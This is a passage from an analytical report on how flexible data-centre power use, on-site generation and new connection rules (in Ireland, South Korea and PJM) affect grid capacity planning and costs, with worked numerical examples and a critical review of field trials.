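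The industry also argues that large customers can lower everyone's average bill by sharing the grid's fixed costs. This is true under some conditions. Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $2 billion a year and sells 20 TWh, so each kilowatt-hour carries 10 cents of fixed cost. A 500 MW data centre running at 80% of capacity adds about 3.5 TWh. If the utility can serve it without new investment, the fixed cost per kilowatt-hour falls to about 8.5 cents.

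The data centre stops lowering the average rate once it adds more than about $350 million a year in fixed costs. If it adds $500 million, the average rate rises to 10.6 cents, unless the data centre pays more than the average.

PJM's auction results suggest that the effect of new demand depends on spare capacity. For 2024/25, PJM had more reserves than it needed and paid $28.92 per megawatt per day, so a new data centre could have used plants that customers were already paying for. For 2028/29, it has no surplus, so extra demand will either need new supply or worsen the shortage.

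The benefit also depends on the data centre opening. If the utility in the example commits to $350 million a year in new fixed costs and the site never draws power, fixed costs for the utility's other customers rise 17.5%, to 11.75 cents per kilowatt-hour, unless a contract makes the developer pay.

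## How flexible use and on-site power change what must be forecast

Contracts can settle who pays for idle capacity, but a utility can build less capacity if a data centre agrees to draw less from the grid at critical times. Engineers call this arrangement a flexible or non-firm connection. It is one form of demand response, which means cutting or shifting electricity use when the grid is short of power, usually in return for payment or a cheaper or faster connection.

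### Planning for the busiest hours

Planners normally treat a data centre as a firm load, meaning that the grid must be able to supply its full power in every hour of the year. Williams, Colangelo and colleagues (2026), in *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers*, put this down to a lack of data on how far large computing sites can cut back. The assumption is expensive because a few hours decide how much capacity an area needs:

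new capacity needed = highest hourly total of (existing load + site's draw) − existing capacity

Suppose an area has 10,000 MW of capacity, excluding reserves, and a peak load of 9,800 MW. A 500 MW data centre that draws full power at the peak needs 300 MW of new capacity. If it cuts its draw by 25% in the busiest hours, it needs 175 MW. If it cuts by 60%, it needs none, and it can still draw 500 MW whenever the existing load is below 9,500 MW. Camus Energy, which sells software for flexible grid connections, told the Capgemini Research Institute that the grid is under strain for fewer than 100 hours a year.

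Flexibility also reduces the cost of forecast errors. In the earlier example of ten correlated 300 MW requests, the best capacity to build was 1,481 MW, and forecast errors cost an average of $81 million a year. If every finished site cut its draw by a quarter at the peak, the best capacity would fall to 1,111 MW and the average cost of errors to about $61 million a year, even though the utility would be just as uncertain about which sites will open.

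In return, it has to forecast how much the sites will really cut, for how long and how often. The number of hours with cuts also grows as more sites join. With a second 500 MW site in the example above and no new capacity, cuts would begin when the existing load passed 9,000 MW instead of 9,500 MW, so they would happen more often.

### Ways to draw less

A data centre can do less computing for a while. Training suits this because the operator can pause a run at a checkpoint. The operator can also cap the power of each GPU or give a job fewer GPUs. Inference is harder to slow down because individual requests generally can't wait without breaking service standards, as Mughees and colleagues point out. But another site with spare GPUs may be able to answer them.

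Alternatively, the site can keep computing and get some of its power from batteries or generators. Lin (2025), in *Distribution and Management of Datacenter Load Decoupling*, measures the energy this equipment must supply:

energy needed = sum over the hours of the cut of (site's total power − its draw from the grid)

A battery must supply 75 MWh to cut a 100 MW site's grid draw by 25 MW for three hours, and 250 MWh to do so for ten hours. Both are far more than power smoothing or emergency backup requires. Diesel generators can run for longer but emit a lot of carbon.

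Lin warns that large data centres can also overshoot when they shift their load to match renewable generation, disrupting the grid's own schedule. In simulations, carbon emissions fell by up to 1.4 times as much when data centres and the grid shared information and control in both directions as when data centres only sent their plans.

### Field trials

In May 2025 Emerald AI, whose software adjusts computing to grid conditions, ran a trial on 256 NVIDIA A100 GPUs at an Oracle data centre in Phoenix, Arizona. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues, 2025) describes the design. The researchers measured beforehand how each job responded to less power, then put it in one of four tiers. Jobs in the strictest tier had to keep their full speed, while the others could lose up to 10%, 25% or 50% of their average output over three to six hours.

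The local utilities required the cluster to cut its power use by 25% for three hours during peak grid demand, taking 15 minutes to ramp down and 15 to ramp back up. Its power use also had to stay below the earlier level afterwards, since a rush of delayed work could create a new peak. The software met these targets on 1 and 3 May. Colangelo and colleagues report that it also made the required cuts in all 33 of their experiments without slowing any job beyond its limit.

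The trial was small. An A100 typically draws up to 400 W, so the 256 GPUs drew at most about 102 kW, and a 25% cut saved about 26 kW. The mix of work also made the cut easier. Across the four mixes tested, between 0% and 44% of the servers ran jobs that had to stay at full speed. At a site where 90% of the work could not slow down, stopping everything else would cut the electricity used for computing by only about 10%.

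In a later, harder trial in London, Emerald AI worked with National Grid, which runs the transmission network in England and Wales, and EPRI on a 130 kW cluster of 96 newer GPUs. Over five days the partners sent 22 events containing more than 200 power targets and ramp limits, some without warning. The software was given no advance information about when jobs would start or finish. Williams and colleagues report that it met every target.

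One test simulated an emergency that followed a lightning strike in 2019, and the cluster cut its power by about 30% within 40 seconds. In other tests, it cut power by 40% in about a minute and held cuts of 10% to 40% for two to ten hours. High-priority jobs ran at nearly full speed because the software slowed or delayed the others.

The London workload consisted of training, fine-tuning and inference in batches, with no users waiting for answers. All 22 events succeeded, but even if they were independent, that record is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 13%. A grid operator relying on these cuts instead of a power station would want much stronger evidence. A 1 GW campus is more than 7,000 times the size of the London cluster, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that large sites will have to coordinate cooling and electrical equipment as well as computing.

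The team also tested moving inference between two 60 kW clusters, one in Ashburn, Virginia, and one in Chicago. It limited each GPU in Ashburn to 375 W for three hours, and a load-balancing program sent more requests to Chicago, where power use rose by 3.1 kW. Users in Ashburn would have waited about 30 milliseconds longer for the first word of an answer. A benchmarking tool generated the requests, although the paper's introduction describes them as live traffic.

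Both cities are in PJM's region. Moving work between them can relieve power lines in Virginia, but it hardly changes the total supply PJM needs. It also adds load in Chicago that a local forecaster wouldn't expect without being told.

Emerald AI employs most of the people who wrote the two papers and sells the software they tested. *The fix for AI's power problem is turning it down* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company raised $150 million in August 2026 at a valuation of $1.05 billion. Utilities and EPRI helped set the tests, which makes the results more credible, but a trial by a team with no financial interest in the software would be better evidence.

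### How much capacity flexibility could free

Colangelo and colleagues cite research suggesting that the US grid could take up to 100 GW of new data centres without extensive construction of power plants or lines, if the centres could cut their power by about 25% for up to 200 hours a year. They describe 200 hours as "far less than 1% of the time", but it is 2.3% of a year. The cuts would reduce the centres' annual energy use by only about 0.6%.

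Agora Energiewende, a German think tank, models a European requirement for data centres to be flexible in 1.5% of hours, which would affect 0.6% of their electricity use. It finds that the requirement would make 4 GW of thermal power stations unnecessary by 2035 and save €500 million a year.

Ember's *Data centre flexibility is drawing attention*, an October 2026 summary of the energy think tank's research, is far more pessimistic about shifting computing. Ember estimates that only about 3% of the world's data-centre capacity will be able to take part by 2030, which would reduce peak demand by less than 0.6% in seven of the nine markets studied. It expects 87% of capacity to run cloud services, companies' own IT and AI inference, which must respond to users immediately.

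The 100 GW is the room on the US grid for sites that can cut their power draw by any method, and filling it would require cuts of about 25 GW. The 3% is the share of data centres that can delay or move their work. If the world has about 214 GW of data centres in 2030, as the forecast cited by the Capgemini Research Institute implies, 3% is about 6 GW. On these numbers, batteries and generators would have to provide most of the 25 GW.

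Ember's figure could be too low. Ember's full report, *Data centres for grids*, notes that data on data centres is limited and that its analysis relies on assumptions from other studies. Data-centre executives in the Capgemini survey expect training to use about a quarter of their electricity in three to five years, which would mean more work could be paused than Ember assumes. The Virginia test also suggests that some inference can move to another site if that site has spare GPUs, though keeping GPUs idle for this would be expensive.

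### What operators have to lose

Cameron McInnes, head of engineering at Barclays, told the institute that operational and reputational risks often outweigh the payments for demand response, especially when downtime costs far more than flexibility could save. Shalabh Jhalawad of Amazon Web Services said data-centre load is not inherently flexible, because many core cloud services can't shift without affecting customers. He said the industry and utilities need to define together what flexibility should mean.

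Slowing a training job for three hours or running on batteries isn't downtime, so the institute's downtime cost of up to $9,000 a minute doesn't apply. The cost of idle equipment is a better comparison. The institute's investment forecast implies roughly $30 billion per gigawatt. At that price, equipment that ran constantly for five years would cost about $685 for every megawatt-hour it used. Agora Energiewende's saving works out at about €500, or roughly $580, per megawatt-hour of flexible demand. Even if data centres received the whole saving, it wouldn't cover the cost of idle equipment.

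Lin makes a similar point about cloud companies. Their electricity costs are small compared with their revenue, so cheaper power or a modest payment gives them little reason to change how they work.

An earlier connection is worth much more. A site that cuts its power by 25% for 200 hours a year gives up the equivalent of 50 hours at full power. If the agreement lets it open one month sooner, it gains about 730 hours, which makes up for more than 14 years of cuts. McInnes's objection is therefore strongest for data centres that already have all the power they need, and much weaker for a new campus waiting for a grid connection.

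*Data centers are ready to negotiate flexibility for speed* (Trabish, 2026) reported in June that cloud companies and utilities both wanted quicker connections but were still looking for common operating guidelines. In the Capgemini survey, only 50% of electricity executives said their companies were designing demand-response programmes specifically for data centres, and 75% said they needed to be more agile in such partnerships. Among data-centre executives, 22% said their companies took part in virtual power plants, which combine many customers' batteries, generators and flexible load so that a grid operator can call on them together.

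### Rules for flexible connections

A FERC order of December 2025 led some US grid operators to change their terms for non-firm transmission service, which Williams and colleagues say may let some data centres connect without a guarantee of full power. More changes are pending, as five regional grid operators have sent FERC their own plans for connecting large customers (Patel, 2026, *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration*). *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026) reports that several of them focused on flexible load and on rules for customers that bring their own capacity.

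Technology companies are also pushing for such terms. Emerald AI, Google and NVIDIA formed an alliance in September 2026 to promote flexible data centres. *Emerald AI, Google and NVIDIA Launch Alliance* (Parker, 2026) presents flexibility as a way to get faster and larger connections. All three companies would gain, since faster connections would let them sell more chips, software and computing.

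Planners can count on flexibility only if they can check it. *Grid Integration of Large Loads* (Matevosyan and Mai, 2026) concludes that data centres need to include flexibility in their designs from an early stage, and that grid operators need enough visibility to trust the load to perform. A contract might, for example, require live power readings, regular tests and equipment that limits the site's draw if the site's own software fails. Without such conditions, a planner might expect a 125 MW cut and get none, leaving the grid 125 MW short when it has no spare capacity.

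### Power on the customer's side of the meter

On-site power can provide the same flexibility, and it can also temporarily replace grid power entirely. The Capgemini Research Institute reports that 29% of data-centre executives have on-site generation and that another 39% plan to add it within one to two years. However, the chart behind these figures refers to "partnerships" for on-site generation. A company may have a partnership before its generators are running, or may build a plant without a partner. The 29% is therefore only a rough guide to how many companies generate their own power, and it doesn't measure how many megawatts they produce.

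Some 86% of the data-centre executives see the ability to "island", or run without the grid during an outage, as a competitive advantage, and 71% expect power on or next to their sites to significantly reduce their reliance on the grid within five years. The institute cites a forecast by the research company Omdia that data centres will generate more than 35 GW of their own power by 2030, about a sixth of the worldwide capacity Omdia expects by then.

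On-site power can serve load that the grid can't yet supply. In Dublin, Pure Data Centre Group and the power company AVK have launched a 110 MW on-site system to supply a data centre before it gets its full grid connection. Meta's site in El Paso, Texas, is due to run on more than 800 small mobile gas turbines for five years from 2027, without any grid connection. This gives the utility five years to build, during which other customers don't have to compete with the site for power. *La autogeneración de energía en centros de datos* (EcoPortal, 2026), a summary of the Ember research, says on-site generation could relieve the grid five times as much as shifting load.

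The survey helps explain why much of this power will come from gas. Most executives in both groups doubt that renewables alone can meet data-centre demand, and most expect small modular reactors to arrive too late. Gas is the near-term favourite, and 68% call it a key source because developers can build gas plants faster. But about six in ten in each group say relying more on gas conflicts with their climate commitments, and 79% of electricity executives fear that today's gas investments could become stranded assets within a decade. The institute concludes that data centres will need a mix of sources, and 82% of data-centre executives and 66% of electricity executives agree.

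### Demand that planners can't see

A site's meter shows only what it takes from the grid:

grid draw = site's total load − on-site generation

Suppose a 500 MW campus runs six gas units of 50 MW each. On most days it draws 200 MW from the grid, so a forecaster working from meter readings would plan for 200 MW. If each unit is out of service 5% of the time, independently of the others, at least one will be out about 26% of the time, and the grid will then have to supply at least 250 MW. If the gas supply fails, the grid may suddenly have to supply all 500 MW.

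A binding limit on the connection solves this problem for the grid. If equipment holds the site's draw from the grid to 200 MW whatever happens to the generators, the planner can use 200 MW as the maximum, and the data centre bears the risk of a breakdown. A connection that promises full backup gives the data centre more security, but the utility needs capacity for most or all of the 500 MW, even though it rarely sells that much power.

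Temporary plants also make long-term forecasts harder. Meta's El Paso site should add nothing to grid demand for five years, but could then add its full load or keep its turbines. BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) warns that companies may have good economic reasons to keep running gas plants they built as a stopgap. It estimates that all the gas plants announced for US data-centre sites would add emissions equal to 10% of the US power sector's 2025 total.

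Switching causes trouble over shorter periods. The Capgemini Research Institute warns that uncoordinated switching between grid power, demand response and islanding makes load less predictable. Ten sites that each move 100 MW to their own generators when the electricity price passes a certain level could remove 1,000 MW of load from the grid at once, much as protective equipment removed 1,500 MW in Virginia in July 2024. Sites can announce a price-driven switch in advance, unlike a fault. The institute recommends agreed switching procedures and shared live data, which would let grid operators prepare.

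### Ireland, South Korea and PJM

Some authorities now require large customers to provide their own sources of power. Ireland has a strong reason to do so, because data centres accounted for 24% of its grid load in 2024, according to Lin. In December 2025, its energy regulator decided that any new data centre seeking a grid connection must have generation or batteries that can meet its full demand, and must send power to the grid when needed.

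Developers in Ireland must also match 80% of their annual demand with additional renewable energy, BloombergNEF reports. A site averaging 100 MW would need to match about 701,000 MWh a year. Because the match is annual, wind farms can satisfy it even if they produce nothing on an evening when the grid is short of power. The rule on generation and batteries addresses such shortages, and BloombergNEF expects that rule to encourage investment in gas.

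South Korea requires much less at first. The Capgemini Research Institute reports that large data centres there must generate 2% of the power they use, rising to 20% by 2040. A 2% share would cut a 100 MW site's demand on the grid by only about 2 MW, even if the generators ran at the peak, so Korean planners still have to forecast nearly all of the load.

PJM's rules are less settled than the institute's report suggests. The report describes a PJM plan under which new large customers would either bring new generation or limit their power use at peak times. FERC rejected most of that plan in October 2026, according to Howland (2026), in *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*. FERC found that cutting off large customers that lack matching generation would intrude on the states' authority and appeared to be discriminatory.

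PJM filed a replacement process on 16 November. PJM (2026) says the new process would study generation and large loads together and cut the expected study time from two years to one. PJM would ask for proof of readiness and money earlier, to remove speculative projects, and would create new transmission services for data centres and other large customers. Studying generation and loads together could help forecasters, because a proposed power station and the campus it is meant to serve would no longer appear as unrelated entries in separate queues.

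Large customers doubt the plan. In *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions*, Miller (2026) of the Corporate Energy Buyers Association, which represents companies that buy a lot of power, argues that the combined queue would slow both new generation and new connections. The plan still needs FERC's approval. BloombergNEF reviewed policies for faster connections in 17 markets and found most of them too new to show how quickly data centres get connected, so there is little experience elsewhere to settle the argument.
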